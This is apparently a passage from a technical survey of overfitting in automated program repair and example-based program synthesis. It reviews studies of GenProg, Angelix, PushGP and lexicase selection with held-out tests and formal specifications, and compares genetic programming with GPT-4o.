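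The developers could also be mistaken. None of them had worked on the original fixes, and each had agreed to spend up to an hour on about 27 patches, or roughly two minutes each. After the study, Le and colleagues wrote to 11 developers who had disagreed with a majority and asked them to look at the patch again, without mentioning the disagreement. Eight replied, and five of them changed their answer to match the majority. Of the other three, one was unsure about a complex expression, one objected to a difference that others might ignore, and one accepted a patch because its intention seemed similar to that of the original fix.

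One disputed patch concerns a stopwatch class in Commons Lang, another Java library. Stopping a paused stopwatch overwrote the time of the pause. The library developers' fix records a new stop time only if the watch is running. Nopol's patch records one only if the stored stop time is −1, the value it has while the watch runs. The research group had called this patch correct, but the independent developers called it wrong.

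Martinez and colleagues defend a very similar Nopol patch as equivalent, because the stored time is −1 while the watch runs and a real time once it is paused. This holds only if no other code in the class stores a time in that field while the watch is running. If a lap-time method did so, the patched stopwatch would keep the lap time when the user stopped it. A judge has to read the rest of the class to check this, which is hard to do in two minutes.

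Running the code can catch some mistakes that readers miss. In the study by Le and colleagues, a randomly generated test exposed a fault in a patch to Commons Math that a research group had labeled correct. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* describes a larger check of 257 patches that researchers had labeled correct. Generated tests flagged 16 of them as faulty, and a second look showed that ten had been mislabeled and six were false alarms. Ten is a minimum, because the tests could have missed other faults.

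### Is the developers' fix the right standard?

Most of these inspections compare a patch with the developers' fix. In their 2025 retrospective, Le Goues and colleagues, who created GenProg, think this standard is probably too strict. Their example is the OpenLDAP repair, which a strict judge would call wrong even though it handles every request tag that the protocol defines. They add that there are infinitely many ways to fix a defect, and that experienced developers often fix the same one differently.

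For their own 2012 article on repair quality, they had chosen some illustrative bugs and described how GenProg's fix for each differed from the natural one. They concede that this method is more subjective than comparison with the developers' fix and impractical for large evaluations. The method also cannot give a failure rate, because they picked the bugs themselves. But readers learn much more from a description of the OpenLDAP patch than from the label "incorrect".

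GenProg's patches for 37 of the 55 defects it reportedly fixed are wrong by any reasonable standard, because they gave wrong outputs on the test suite's own inputs. Among the 16 defects with only wrong but plausible patches, Qi and colleagues describe three whose patches a more lenient judge might accept. In lighttpd, the patch lets the server start even if its configuration file contains an unknown setting. In PHP and in the network analyzer Wireshark, patches avoid a memory error by never freeing some memory, which programmers sometimes do when such a bug is hard to fix. Accepting all three would raise the number of defects GenProg fixed correctly from two to five.

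The objection is stronger for another part of the benchmark. Qi and colleagues found that 36 of the 105 "defects" were deliberate changes to what the program did, not bug fixes. The benchmark treated the old behavior as a fault. In these cases, the best description of the right behavior may be the new version, which a repair system doesn't have. Failing to reproduce such a change is therefore weak evidence that the system can't fix bugs.

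Qi and colleagues also use a looser standard when the purpose is different. ClearView learns how a program normally behaves and patches it while it is running, so that it survives an attack. Testers tried to exploit ten security holes in the Firefox browser, and ClearView's patches closed nine. Qi and colleagues count all nine as successes, although they say only that at least four are correct. The goal was to keep the browser working, and the correct response to a malicious page is sometimes unclear.

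Le Goues and colleagues likewise argue that a patch installed automatically may need a different standard from one that a programmer will use as a hint. The patch that removed libtiff's overflow check would be dangerous to install, but it could still help a programmer find the check that needs fixing.

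## Repair experiments judged by held-out tests

Judging patches by reading them is slow, and careful readers sometimes disagree. Held-out tests are a faster check. In 2015, Smith and colleagues gave each repair tool one test suite and scored its patches with a second, independent one. If both suites are correct, a patch that passes the first but fails any test in the second is overfitted.

The method needs programs with two good test suites, and few real projects have even one. The researchers therefore turned to homework.

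### Student programs with two test suites

Their benchmark, IntroClass, comes from an introductory C course at the University of California, Davis. Students wrote six small programs, which compute a checksum, reverse the digits of a number, turn a score into a grade, find the median of three numbers, find the smallest of four, and count syllables. The instructor's solutions are 13 to 24 lines long. Students could submit as often as they liked before the deadline, and a grading program reported how many tests they had passed, but not which ones. The researchers collected 998 different buggy programs from the submission histories.

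For each assignment, the instructor wrote one suite from the written requirements, dividing the possible inputs into groups that a program should treat alike and picking one input from each group. The researchers made the other suite with KLEE, a tool that analyzes a program to find inputs that send it down different paths. They ran KLEE on the instructor's solution and added tests by hand where needed, until the suite covered every branch of that solution. Each suite has six to ten tests.

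In the main experiment, GenProg and RSRepair (which the paper calls by an earlier name, TrpAutoRepair) tried to repair the 778 programs that passed some of the instructor's tests and failed others. The KLEE tests were held out. Each tool used the full instructor's suite and random samples of 75%, 50% and 25% of it. At each suite size, each tool made 20 attempts per program with different random seeds, for a total of 62,240 attempts per tool.

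### Results on the second suite

GenProg patched 60% of the programs at least once, and RSRepair patched 57%. Every patch passed all the tests the tool had been given. On the held-out tests, the median patch from each tool passed only 75%, and the means were 68.7% for GenProg and 72.1% for RSRepair. At least half of the patches failed at least one held-out test. AE, GenProg's successor, did worse, with a median of 50%.

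These pass rates don't show which behavior a patch broke. A patch that passes 75% of a suite of eight tests fails two, and those failures could come from one rare case or from the loss of the program's main function.

Patches passed more held-out tests when the tools were given more of the instructor's tests. The trend was statistically significant for both tools, but the results varied so much that the number of tests was a poor predictor of how any one patch would do.

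The source of the tests mattered more. When the researchers swapped the suites, so that the tools used the KLEE tests and the instructor's tests were held out, the patches did much worse. *Quality of Automated Program Repair on Real-World Defects* (Motwani, Soto and colleagues), a later study by some of the same researchers, reports that patches made with the KLEE tests passed about 50% of held-out tests, compared with about 80% for patches made with the instructor's tests. The comparison isn't quite fair, because a different suite scored each group of patches and the tools did not patch the same bugs in both cases. The instructor's tests may have been harder to pass.

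The quality of the original program also mattered, but differently for each tool. RSRepair tended to do more harm to better programs. GenProg broke more held-out tests than it fixed when the original program passed less than 75% of the tests given to the tool, and above that level it fixed about as many as it broke. The paper also concludes that both tools did more good than harm to the worst programs, which doesn't fit its result for GenProg. Some harm to good programs is expected, because a program that already passes nearly every test has few failures to fix and many passing tests that a patch could break, but most software that people maintain is in that position.

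### One program under both suites

One student's attempt at the median assignment shows how a patch can pass one suite and fail the other. In outline, where "between" means strictly between:

```
median(n1, n2, n3):
    if n1 = n2, or n1 = n3, or n1 is between n2 and n3: return n1
    if n2 = n3, or n2 is between n1 and n3: return n2
    if n1 < n3 < n2: return n3
```

The last line should also cover the case where n2 < n3 < n1. Without it, the program ends without an answer for inputs such as 2, 0, 1.

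GenProg repaired this program using the KLEE tests. In one run, it deleted part of the first condition and added a new line after it that returns n3 whenever n2 < n1. In another run, it added a final instruction to return n3 if nothing else applied. The table lists every test that at least one of the three programs failed.

| Input | Suite | Median | Student's program | First patch | Second patch |
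|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 0, 1 | KLEE | 1 | no answer | 1 | 1 |
| 8, 2, 6 | Instructor | 6 | no answer | 6 | 6 |
| 6, 2, 8 | Instructor | 6 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| 8, 6, 2 | Instructor | 6 | 6 | 2 | 6 |

Both patches pass all six KLEE tests. On the instructor's seven tests, the student's buggy program passes six, the first patch passes five, and the second patch passes all seven. The first patch thus made the program worse, but the KLEE tests could not detect this.

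Three different numbers can come in six orders. The instructor's suite tests all six, but the KLEE suite tests only three, because half of its inputs contain repeated numbers. The KLEE tests cover every branch of the instructor's solution, but a student's program can divide the cases differently.

The second patch is right for every input. Smith and colleagues treat it as flawed because they consider the student's checks for equal numbers incorrect, but when two of three numbers are equal, that number is the median.

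### Trimming, voting and the students' own fixes

GenProg trims its patches. Smith and colleagues compared trimmed and untrimmed versions of the same patches and found no significant difference in how many tests they passed. GenProg's developers had suggested that trimming would reduce overfitting because a short patch has less room to treat the tested inputs as special cases, but the first median patch is short and still wrong.

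The researchers also tried combining patches, since if several patches for one bug fail on different inputs, most of them may still be right on any given input. Whenever 20 attempts produced at least three patches, they built a program that ran all the patches and returned the most common answer. For GenProg, this was no better than using a single patch. For RSRepair, the gain was negligible when the tool had generated its patches using the KLEE tests. Patches for the same bug start from the same program and pass the same tests, so they probably share many of their mistakes.

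Many of the students' final submissions, which served as a human comparison, also failed held-out tests. The median student did slightly better than the tools, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the students' results varied more. The students were beginners, so this is an easy standard for the tools to meet. The students could also read the requirements but not the tests, while the tools had the tests but not the requirements.

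### Repair by constraint solving

GenProg and RSRepair make edits largely at random and see what passes. Other tools use the tests to work out what the repaired code has to do. Le, Thung and colleagues (2018), in *Overfitting in semantics-based automated program repair*, examined whether these tools overfit less. Their main subject was Angelix, which works roughly as follows:

1. It finds expressions that are likely to be faulty, such as the condition of an if statement.
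2. It runs a test with a symbol in place of the expression's value and works out which values would make the test pass. This is called symbolic execution.
3. It uses a constraint solver to build a new expression that produces those values, changing the original as little as possible.
4. It runs the whole test suite. If a test fails, it adds that test to the ones it reasons about and tries again.

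The new expression must fit the examples, but many expressions may fit. Suppose a test requires the answer 1 when x is 1 and y is 2. Both "x" and "y − x" fit. If the faulty expression was "x − y", Angelix would select "y − x" because it resembles the original. That is a sensible guess, but passing the test doesn't show that it is right.

Le and colleagues also ran Angelix with two other methods of building expressions, CVC4 and Enumerative, and tested its predecessor, SemFix. They used 225 IntroClass programs that failed at least one of the instructor's tests and produced a type of output Angelix could handle, along with 651 bugs from Codeflaws, a collection of programs written for online programming contests. For the Codeflaws bugs, they gave the tools the tests available to contestants, about three per program, and held out the organizers' private tests, about 40 per program.

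| Tool | IntroClass patches | Failed a held-out test | Codeflaws patches | Failed a held-out test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angelix | 81 | 61 (75%) | 81 | 44 (54%) |
| Angelix with CVC4 | 71 | 57 (80%) | 91 | 76 (84%) |
| Angelix with Enumerative | 59 | 48 (81%) | 92 | 80 (87%) |
| SemFix | 99 | 86 (87%) | 56 | 38 (68%) |

More than half of each tool's patches failed a held-out test, so overfitting doesn't depend on random or evolutionary search. These figures can't show whether constraint solving is better or worse than GenProg's method, because Smith and colleagues reported the share of tests passed rather than the share of patches that failed, and used a larger set of programs.

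The search method seems to affect how often overfitting occurs. The first three rows of the table differ only in how the tool builds the new expression, yet the failure rate on Codeflaws ranges from 54% to 87%. The researchers suggest that CVC4 and Enumerative did worse because they build the new expression without using the original, so the two can be very different. Staying close to the original is often a good guess when most of the program is right.

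Le and colleagues concluded that test-suite size made little difference to these tools, and that the tools might be safer than GenProg when tests are scarce. Their own tables only weakly support this. On IntroClass, Angelix's failure rate fell slightly but steadily as tests were added, from 84% with a quarter of the instructor's tests to 81% with half, 79% with three quarters and 75% with all of them. A tool whose patches fail 84% of the time is not safe to use with a weak suite.

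A single extra test can also determine whether a patch passes the held-out tests. On another faulty median program, Angelix had a quarter of the instructor's tests and based its patch on the input 6, 2, 8. The patch gave a wrong answer for 8, 2, 6. With half of the tests, Angelix also used 8, 2, 6 and produced a patch that passed every held-out test.

The effect of the tests' source varied by tool. Angelix's failure rate was about the same with KLEE tests (73%) as with the instructor's (75%). When CVC4 or Enumerative built the expressions, the rate rose from about 80% to 95%.

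### Held-out tests for real Java defects

Researchers can test student programs thoroughly, but a 20-line program with eight tests is a poor model of a large project. Motwani and colleagues applied the same method to 357 real defects from Defects4J. They ran Java versions of GenProg and RSRepair, along with two tools that draw on human fixes. Par applies 12 templates based on common fixes by programmers. SimFix looks for similar code elsewhere in the project and adapts it, using patterns of change common in developers' patches.

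Between them, the tools patched 106 of the defects. To make held-out tests, the researchers ran the test generator EvoSuite on the developers' fixed version of the code and recorded that version's outputs as the expected answers. They kept only the 71 defects for which the new tests covered every statement in the methods the developers had changed and at least 80% of the statements in the surrounding classes. The median held-out suite had 648 tests.

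The last two columns of the table compare the best patch for each defect with the original buggy program.

| Tool | Patches that failed a held-out test | Defects where the best patch passed more tests | Defects where the best patch passed fewer tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 76% | 33% | 24% |
| RSRepair | 81% | 32% | 42% |
| Par | 86% | 20% | 40% |
| SimFix | 54% | 46% | 17% |

The average patch passed about 96% of the held-out tests, fewer than the 98.3% that the buggy programs had passed. A real defect usually affects a small part of a program's behavior, so a patch can do serious damage and still pass nearly all the tests. Across all four tools, the best patch improved the score in only 35% of cases and lowered it in 28%. Even these figures overstate how well the tools would perform in practice, since a user without the held-out tests would not know which patch was best.

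Motwani and colleagues argue that this method never labels a correct patch as wrong. That is true only if the developers intended everything that the generated tests check. EvoSuite records whatever the fixed program does, including incidental details, and a correct patch might differ in one of them. Generated tests also raised a few false alarms in the check of 257 patches described earlier. But false alarms alone are unlikely to explain failure rates of 54% to 86%, and the tests must also have missed some faults.

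Some of the earlier findings held up on real defects. Again, combining a defect's patches by voting brought no improvement. GenProg and RSRepair again produced better patches from human-written tests than from generated ones, although this comparison was possible on only 12 and 13 defects, respectively. Par produced better patches from generated tests, but on only two defects. For 31 of the 68 defects the researchers considered, the generated tests did not reveal the bug, so a repair tool would have had no failing test to work from.

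Motwani and colleagues did not clearly confirm the earlier finding that better coverage improves patches. They measured coverage as the share of statements that the tests ran, whereas Smith and colleagues had used the number of tests as a stand-in. Larger suites gave slightly better patches, but for three of the four tools, higher coverage was associated with slightly worse ones. The largest effect of coverage, for Par, was a loss of 0.1 percentage points in the pass rate for each extra percentage point of coverage. The pass rate may be too insensitive to show a benefit, since even the buggy programs pass 98% of the tests.

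### Checking patches against a formal specification

A held-out suite is also finite, so it can miss bugs. In the median assignment, neither suite contains an input whose second and third numbers are equal but whose first is different. A program that wrongly returned the first number in that case, such as 5 for the input 5, 3, 3, could pass all 13 tests.

A formal specification avoids this gap by stating what must be true for every input. For the median, it could require the answer to be one of the three inputs, with at most one input smaller than it and at most one larger. For *An Empirical Study on the Suitability of Test-based Patch Acceptance Criteria* (2025), Zemín, Godio and colleagues wrote specifications for all six IntroClass assignments. They then used Pex, which combines symbolic execution with constraint solving, to search for inputs on which a patched program broke its specification.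 When Pex found one, they ran the patched program on it to confirm the failure.

They tested GenProg, Angelix, Nopol and AutoFix. AutoFix repairs programs written in Eiffel and generates its own tests from contracts, which are conditions written into the code. The other three tools could use both IntroClass suites, including the tests that Smith and colleagues had held out.

| Tool | Buggy programs | Programs with a patch | Programs with a correct patch |
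|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 570 | 127 | 30 |
| Angelix | 359 | 89 | 23 |
| Nopol | 297 | 32 | 6 |
| AutoFix | 477 | 1 | 0 |

Only about a quarter of the programs that GenProg or Angelix patched had a correct patch, as did about a fifth of those that Nopol patched. The true fractions could be lower, since the researchers counted a patch as correct if Pex found no failure within its limits. The tools worked on versions of the benchmark in different languages, so the table can't be used to rank them. AutoFix's single patch is little evidence of how well repair with contracts works. On 204 other Eiffel defects, 59% of AutoFix's patches were correct on manual inspection, according to Motwani and colleagues.

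Zemín and colleagues also checked how many wrong patches held-out tests miss. They ran both IntroClass test suites on 2,120 different Angelix patches that Le and colleagues had published. Of these, 422 passed every test, but only 80 of those met the specification. The other 342 (81%) were wrong. The failure rates that Le and colleagues reported are therefore probably too low.

The 81% figure may not generalize to other patches that pass held-out tests. The patches came from many experiments, often with several for the same student's program, and 272 of the 342 wrong ones were for a single assignment, finding the smallest of four numbers. A suite of a thousand tests for a Java class may catch more wrong patches than the 16 tests for that assignment.

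The researchers then gave the tools much larger test suites. For the median assignment, they added 125 tests, one for every combination of three integers from −2 to 2. They added about 100 tests to each of the other assignments, and about 1,000 in a further experiment.

GenProg's results with these suites are hard to believe. With about 100 extra tests, the number of programs it patched doubled to 256, while the number with a correct patch fell from 30 to 10. Zemín and colleagues attribute this to the randomness of the search. But any program that passes the larger suite also passes the smaller one, so extra tests should make patches harder to find. GenProg also reportedly patched 67 median programs, none of them correctly. A program that only compares its three inputs with one another and passes all 125 new tests must be correct for every input, because those tests cover every possible ordering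 of three inputs, including ties. Unless many of the student programs used constants or arithmetic, a fault in the test harness seems more likely than chance.

The other tools' results make more sense. With about 100 extra tests, the number of programs Nopol patched fell from 32 to eight, and six of them still had a correct patch. Angelix went from 89 patched programs to 36, but the number with a correct patch rose from 23 to 33. The extra tests ruled out wrong patches that Angelix would have accepted, and in some cases it then found a correct one. With about 1,000 extra tests, Angelix ran out of time on 69 programs, and the number with a correct patch fell to 16.

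## Programs evolved or synthesized from examples

A repair tool starts with a program that already does most things right, whereas a system that writes a program from scratch may have only a list of inputs and their correct outputs to describe the task. The search can return any program that matches these examples, whatever it does on other inputs.

Researchers call this task program synthesis from examples. They usually divide the examples into training cases, which the search uses as fitness cases, and unseen cases, which serve as held-out tests. A program generalizes if it also gets the unseen cases right.

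### How often evolved programs fail on unseen cases

*General Program Synthesis Benchmark Suite* (Helmuth and Spector, 2015) collects 29 programming exercises for beginners. Twenty-three came from an interactive textbook, and the other six are the IntroClass assignments without the students' buggy code. Most exercises have 100 to 200 training cases and about ten times as many unseen cases. The cases are mostly random inputs, with some hand-picked edge cases.

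PushGP, a genetic programming system that evolves programs in the Push language, was run 100 times on each problem. A run counted as a success only if its program got every training case and every unseen case right. With the best of three selection methods, PushGP succeeded at least once on 22 problems.

In *Improving Generalization of Evolved Programs through Automatic Simplification*, Helmuth, McPhee and colleagues (2017) studied 899 programs that had passed every training case, nearly all of them from these runs. About 35% failed at least one unseen case. The table combines the counts in the two papers to give failure rates for the ten problems with the most failures and for two with very few.

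| Problem | Task | Passed all training cases | Also passed all unseen cases | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super Anagrams | Does one string contain all the letters of another? | 14 | 0 | 100% |
| Compare String Lengths | Is each of three strings longer than the one before? | 60 | 7 | 88% |
| Small Or Large | Print "small" below 1,000, "large" from 2,000, otherwise nothing | 33 | 5 | 85% |
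| Last Index of Zero | Find the last zero in a list | 78 | 21 | 73% |
| Digits | Print a number's digits in reverse order | 24 | 7 | 71% |
| Median | Print the median of three numbers | 93 | 45 | 52% |
| Negative To Zero | Replace the negative numbers in a list with 0 | 72 | 45 | 38% |
| Mirror Image | Is one list the reverse of another? | 97 | 78 | 20% |
| Smallest | Print the smallest of four numbers | 100 | 81 | 19% |
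| String Lengths Backwards | Print the lengths of strings, last string first | 80 | 66 | 18% |
| Replace Space with Newline | Replace spaces and count the other characters | 54 | 51 | 6% |
| Number IO | Add two numbers | 100 | 98 | 2% |

Three of these problems have yes-or-no answers, and programs for such problems often fail on unseen cases. *PSB2* (Helmuth and Kelly, 2021) suggests this is because, with only two possible answers, a program can easily give the right one without solving the problem.

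Suppose a program for Compare String Lengths wrongly answers yes when the first string is the shortest and the other two are equally long. If the lengths are random numbers from 0 to 49, the program is wrong about 1% of the time. It would have a 37% chance of passing 100 random training cases, but it would almost certainly fail at least one of 1,000 unseen cases.

Even 1,000 unseen cases can miss a small mistake. In Small Or Large, the input is a whole number from −10,000 to 10,000. A program that printed "small" for everything below 1,010 instead of 1,000 would be wrong on only ten inputs, and it would pass 1,000 random cases about 61% of the time. A hand-picked case at 1,000 would expose the mistake.

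PushGP's scoring may also have contributed to overfitting. On five problems (Super Anagrams, Compare String Lengths, Mirror Image, Median and Smallest), it scored each case only as right or wrong, with no credit for coming close. All five are among the ten problems with the most failures. Helmuth and Spector suggest that a more informative score might help, but Last Index of Zero and Negative To Zero had more informative scores and still produced many overfitted programs.

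Helmuth and Kelly introduced a second suite of 25 harder problems, only one of which has a yes-or-no answer. Each problem has 200 training cases, including all the hand-picked ones, and 2,000 unseen cases. PushGP solved 13 of the problems. Their figures imply that about 284 programs passed the training cases and that about 10% of these failed on unseen ones.

Most of the failures came from two problems: checking whether a tweet exceeds 140 characters, where 11 of 42 programs failed, and returning the middle of a string, where 9 of 66 failed. The overall failure rate was lower than in the first suite, but the experiments on the second suite used different problems, more training cases for most of them, and a different mutation method. Helmuth and Kelly also simplified every program before running the unseen cases, which by itself reduces failures.

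### Removing code that the training cases don't need

Evolved programs usually contain code that has no effect on their training results. *Effective Simplification of Evolved Push Programs Using a Simple, Stochastic Hill-climber* (Spector and Helmuth, 2014) described a way to remove this code to make the programs easier to read. Push suits this method because almost any sequence of its instructions will run. An instruction that lacks the data it needs does nothing.

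The procedure works as follows:

1. Run the program on every training case and record its error on each.
2. Remove one or two random pieces of the program or, one time in five, remove some parentheses.
3. Run the smaller program on the same cases. Keep it if every error is unchanged, and otherwise go back to the previous version.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times, such as 10,000.

A simplified program gives the same training results as the original, but it can behave differently on other inputs. Suppose a program finds the smallest of four numbers, but one instruction makes the answer wrong whenever the first number is 87. If no training case starts with 87, the procedure can remove that instruction and accidentally fix the program. Algebraic simplification, such as replacing x + 0 with x, could not fix the error, because it preserves the output for every input.

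Helmuth and colleagues noticed such accidental fixes in earlier experiments, so their 2017 study measured how often they happen. They compared the original procedure with four variants that edit the program's genome, the list of instructions from which PushGP builds the program:

- The basic variant silences one to four instructions at a time, so that they don't appear in the finished program.
- A second variant sometimes restores a silenced instruction while silencing others, which can help when the search reaches a dead end.
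- A third sometimes replaces an instruction with one that does nothing. This is useful because some Push programs use the number of waiting instructions as a constant, whatever those instructions are.
- The fourth combines all these steps.

Helmuth and colleagues applied each of five simplification methods 100 times to each of 899 programs. Most programs shrank to half their original size or less. When the original had failed at least one unseen case, 34% of the simplified versions passed all of them. Only about 1.3% of the simplified versions failed an unseen case when the original had passed them all. Simplification raised the share of programs that passed every unseen case from 65% to 76%. The methods did not differ significantly in generalization, and Helmuth and colleagues recommend always using one of them.

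These percentages come from nearly 450,000 simplifications of only 899 programs, and problems with many programs count the most. The effect also varied by problem, with the Median programs improving by as much as 25 percentage points and the results for Double Letters getting worse. Double Letters had only six programs, and the original procedure broke one of them in 63 of 100 attempts. The procedure presumably removed code that no training case needed but some unseen cases did, much as GenProg removed POST from nullhttpd.

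By contrast, trimming GenProg's patches made no significant difference in the experiments by Smith and colleagues. A likely reason is that a GenProg patch is only a few edits to a human-written program, so there is little to trim, whereas an evolved program consists entirely of code generated by the search.

### Do smaller programs generalize better?

Helmuth and colleagues conclude more broadly that smaller evolved programs tend to generalize better. Among programs that originally failed, simplified versions smaller than about size 25 were much more likely than larger ones to pass the unseen cases. The five problems with the worst generalization were also among those with the largest simplified programs. Helmuth and colleagues suspect that large programs contain many ad hoc parts that each fit a few training cases.

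Comparing different problems is weak evidence for this, because a hard problem may both need a larger program and be harder to get right on every input. Comparing programs before and after simplification avoids this difficulty, but it supports only the narrower claim that removing code the training cases don't need often helps. The original procedure produced the smallest programs of the five methods but ranked last for generalization, though not significantly.

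Older research on program size gave mixed results. Evolved programs often keep growing without any improvement in their scores, which researchers call bloat. Many of them expected that controlling bloat would also reduce overfitting. Gonçalves (2016), in *An Exploration of Generalization and Overfitting in Genetic Programming*, a doctoral dissertation, reviewed experiments that tried this:

- In 1999, Cavaretta and Chellapilla penalized large programs in a credit-approval task. The programs became much smaller, but their errors on unseen data stayed about the same.
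- In 2003, Becker and Seshadri added a similar penalty when evolving rules for trading stocks, and the rules did better on later market data.
- In 2005, Mahler and colleagues tried one method of size control on three problems. Strong settings made generalization worse on the first problem and better on the second, and made no significant difference on the third.
- In 2006, Gagné and colleagues more than halved program size on five of six datasets without any real gain in generalization.

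Gonçalves concludes that the evidence does not support a general claim that smaller programs generalize better. He cites work showing that systems without bloat can overfit and that bloated programs can generalize well. He suggests that where small programs did do better, they may have done so because the search explored small programs more thoroughly.

Size is also a poor measure of how complicated a program's behavior is. Gonçalves points out that the cosine function takes one instruction but produces a wave, while a long sum of simple terms may produce nearly a straight line.

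The older results don't contradict the 2017 experiment. They mostly concern predicting numbers or categories, and most of the methods penalized size during the search, which changes the programs that evolve. Simplification after the search only removes parts of a program that already passes. A short program can still be wrong, like the very simple function that passed all five tests in the majority example.

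### Lexicase selection

The selection method that solved 22 problems in the first suite was lexicase selection. The usual alternative, tournament selection, draws a few programs at random and picks the one with the lowest total error as a parent for the next generation. Lexicase selection never adds up the errors. Helmuth, Pantridge and Spector (2019), in *Lexicase Selection of Specialists*, describe how it chooses each parent:

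1. Start with the whole population and put the training cases in random order.
2. Take the first case and keep only the programs with the lowest error on it.
3. If one program remains, it becomes the parent. Otherwise, repeat step 2 with the next case.
4. If several programs remain after the last case, pick one of them at random.

The table shows an invented population of four programs and their errors on three cases.

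| Program | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Total error | Chance of becoming the parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 1/3 |
| Q | 0 | 7 | 5 | 12 | 1/6 |
| R | 3 | 3 | 5 | 11 | 0 |
| S | 9 | 0 | 4 | 13 | 1/2 |

If case 1 comes first, P and Q remain. P then becomes the parent if case 2 is next, and Q does if case 3 is next. Working through all six orders gives the chances in the last column. R has the lowest total error, so it would win any tournament it entered, but lexicase selection never picks it because it isn't the best on any case. P has the highest total error and still becomes the parent a third of the time.

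Helmuth and colleagues call programs like P specialists. A specialist may have solved part of the problem completely, and its descendants can build on that. In one run, 45 correct programs appeared in the same generation, all children of one parent whose total error was in the worst quarter of its generation. To test whether specialists matter, the researchers removed the programs with the worst total error before each selection. Lexicase selection then solved problems less often and kept the population less diverse.

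Lexicase selection also depends on the mix of cases. Hernandez, Saini and Moore (2024), in *Lexicase Selection Parameter Analysis*, point out that if a case appears several times in the training set, one of its copies is more likely to come early in the random order. If case 1 appeared twice in the table, S's chance of being selected would fall from 1/2 to 1/3, and P's and Q's chances would rise.

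On the first benchmark suite, lexicase selection solved 22 problems and tournament selection solved 13, counting only programs that passed the unseen cases. This doesn't show that lexicase selection reduces overfitting, because the higher count may come from finding more programs that pass the training cases. The failure rates in the first table all come from runs that used lexicase selection. It changes which programs become parents, but the search still accepts any program that passes the training cases.

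### Random subsets of the training cases

Another way to change the search is random down-sampling, which scores programs on a new random subset of the training cases in each generation. Its main advantage, according to *A Performance Analysis of Lexicase-Based and Traditional Selection Methods in GP* (2024), is that with only 10% of the cases, the search can run for ten times as many generations with the same amount of computation.

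Gonçalves tested whether using only part of the training data in each generation also reduces overfitting. He evolved formulas that predict three properties of drugs, such as toxicity, from hundreds of measurements of each molecule. When each generation used half or more of the training data, the formulas kept improving on that data while their errors on other molecules grew. When each generation used 5% of the data or a single molecule, there was little overfitting. The formulas evolved with 5% predicted all three properties of unseen molecules significantly better than formulas from ordinary genetic programming.

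Geiger, Briesch and colleagues (2025), in *Was Tournament Selection All We Ever Needed?*, found a similar benefit on seven problems that involved fitting formulas to data. The down-sampled runs used 10% of the training cases per generation and no extra generations, so they did about a tenth of the work. In most settings, down-sampling still narrowed the gap between errors on training and unseen data, although it made little difference on the smallest problems. Tournament selection benefited most, and with down-sampling it did about as well as a version of lexicase selection for continuous errors, in about 40% less time.

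They conclude that tournament selection might have been enough, at least for fitting formulas. For program synthesis, they cite other work in which lexicase selection still performed better, even with down-sampling. They report that adding down-sampling to lexicase selection reduced overfitting there only slightly or not at all.

One possible reason is that lexicase selection already leaves out most cases each time it picks a parent. In the 2019 study, it rarely used more than half of them and often used fewer than a quarter. Another is that a program synthesis run can stop at the first program that passes every training case, whereas a run that evolves a formula can keep fitting noisy data more closely for thousands of generations.

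Down-sampling helps program synthesis systems solve more problems. In *Untangling the Effects of Down-Sampling and Selection in Genetic Programming* (2023), which tested it with tournament selection, at least one form of down-sampling significantly raised success on five of six problems. A random subset of test cases can leave out an important case for several generations, so *Informed Down-Sampled Lexicase Selection* (2023) proposed choosing cases on which the current programs behave differently. With PushGP, this greatly improved results on three problems but worsened them on Small Or Large. These gains could come from a longer or better search, so they aren't evidence of less overfitting.

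None of these methods shows whether the final program generalizes. In 2021, Sobania and Rothlauf proposed a measure of this that needs no correct outputs beyond those in the training cases. Their method continues the search after the first success, collects many programs that pass the training cases, runs them on new inputs, and finds the largest group that gives identical outputs. The larger that group's share of the programs, the more likely its members are to generalize. Like voting among patches, this can mislead if the programs make the same mistake.

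### Richer languages and formal checkers

Synthesis tools that don't use evolution can also overfit. Many of them take a formal specification and a grammar that defines the programs they may write. Such a tool finds a program that fits the current examples, and a checker then searches for an input on which the program breaks the specification. If the checker finds one, the tool adds it to the examples and tries again.

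In *Overfitting in Synthesis*, Padhi, Millstein and colleagues (2019) found that the leading synthesis tools did much worse when the grammar allowed more kinds of programs. They argue that this was due to overfitting as well as the larger number of programs to search.

Suppose the task is to double a number, and the examples so far are 1 → 2 and 2 → 4. If the grammar allows only formulas of the form ax + b, only 2x fits both examples, and the tool is finished. If the grammar also allows conditions, the tool may propose "2 if x is 1, otherwise 4". The checker then returns the counterexample 3 → 6. The tool can add another condition for that input, and for every new example after it.

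The checker rejects each of these programs, so the user never receives a wrong one. But each rejection requires another round, and the tool may run out of time. Padhi and colleagues prove "no-free-lunch" theorems, which establish a fundamental trade-off between how much a grammar can express and how well a synthesizer performs. A very small grammar, however, may not contain any correct program.

One proposed remedy for overfitting is to run several copies of a synthesis tool in parallel, each with a different grammar. The copy with a small grammar can quickly find a simple program if one is enough, and the copies with richer grammars handle harder tasks. This works well with a checker, because any program that passes the check is correct. If the tool has only a fixed list of examples, the first copy to finish could return an overfitted program.

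Counterexample-driven genetic programming uses the same kind of checker with an evolving population. The search scores programs on a small set of fitness cases. When a program passes them all, the checker tests it against the specification. If the program fails, the checker returns an input that it handles incorrectly, and the search adds that input to the fitness cases for the whole population.

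Suppose the task is to find the median of three numbers and the only cases are 1, 2, 3 and 3, 2, 1. A program that always returns 2 passes both. The checker might return 5, 7, 9 as a counterexample, since the median must be one of the inputs and 2 is not. Once the search adds that case, the program no longer gets a perfect score. Random cases would also catch this program quickly, but a checker can find an error that affects one input in a billion.

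However, someone has to write the specification, and the checker has to reason about the evolved programs, which is difficult when they contain loops. Some repair systems instead evolve new tests alongside the patches. This removes the need for a checker, but someone still has to determine the correct output for each new test.

### Comparisons with language models

Language models can work from a written description as well as from examples. Hernandez, Saini and colleagues (2025) compared PushGP with OpenAI's GPT-4o on the 25 problems of the second suite in *GP and LLMs for Program Synthesis*. They made 100 attempts at each problem with each setup, and counted a problem as solved if at least one program passed all the training cases and all 2,000 unseen cases.

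| System | Information about the task | Problems solved with 200 examples | Problems solved with 50 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| PushGP | Examples | 17 | 14 |
| GPT-4o | Examples | 15 | 14 |
| GPT-4o | Description | 13 | 13 |
| GPT-4o | Description and examples | 18 | 18 |

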